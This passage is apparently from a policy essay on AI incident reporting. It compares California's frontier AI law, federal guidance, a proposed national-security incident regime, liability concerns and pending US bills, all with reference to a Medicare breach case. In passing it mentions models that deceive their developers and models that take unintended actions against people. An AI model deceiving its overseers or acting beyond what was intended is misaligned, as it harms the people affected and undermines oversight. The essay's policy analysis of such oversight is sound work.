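California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from the largest developers.

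The California law probably didn't cover the Medicare breach. It counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but nothing public suggests that this happened. If the law had applied, its 15-day limit would have expired on about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. The federal guidance has a broader definition of an incident but sets no deadline that developers must meet.

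*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) proposes a stricter system than either of these. Before release, developers would write down why their model does not endanger national security. They would then have to report any event that weakens one of those claims within 24 hours of discovering it, and the government could order an investigation into the cause. This would connect incidents to tests, because officials could use each report to identify which earlier conclusion they could no longer trust. However, the system starts at public release, so it would need to be extended to cover models still in training or testing.

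Any compulsory reporting system has to deal with companies' fear of lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed, and when engineers knew, helps prevent the next incident but could be just as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. That seems sensible, provided the protection covers the reporting and not the harm itself. A company that ignored repeated warnings should still be held responsible, even if it reported the incident on time.

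Congress may legislate before the Force's ideas have any effect. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, a month before the Force's report is due. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. A bipartisan draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Both provisions are directly relevant to the Medicare case. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).
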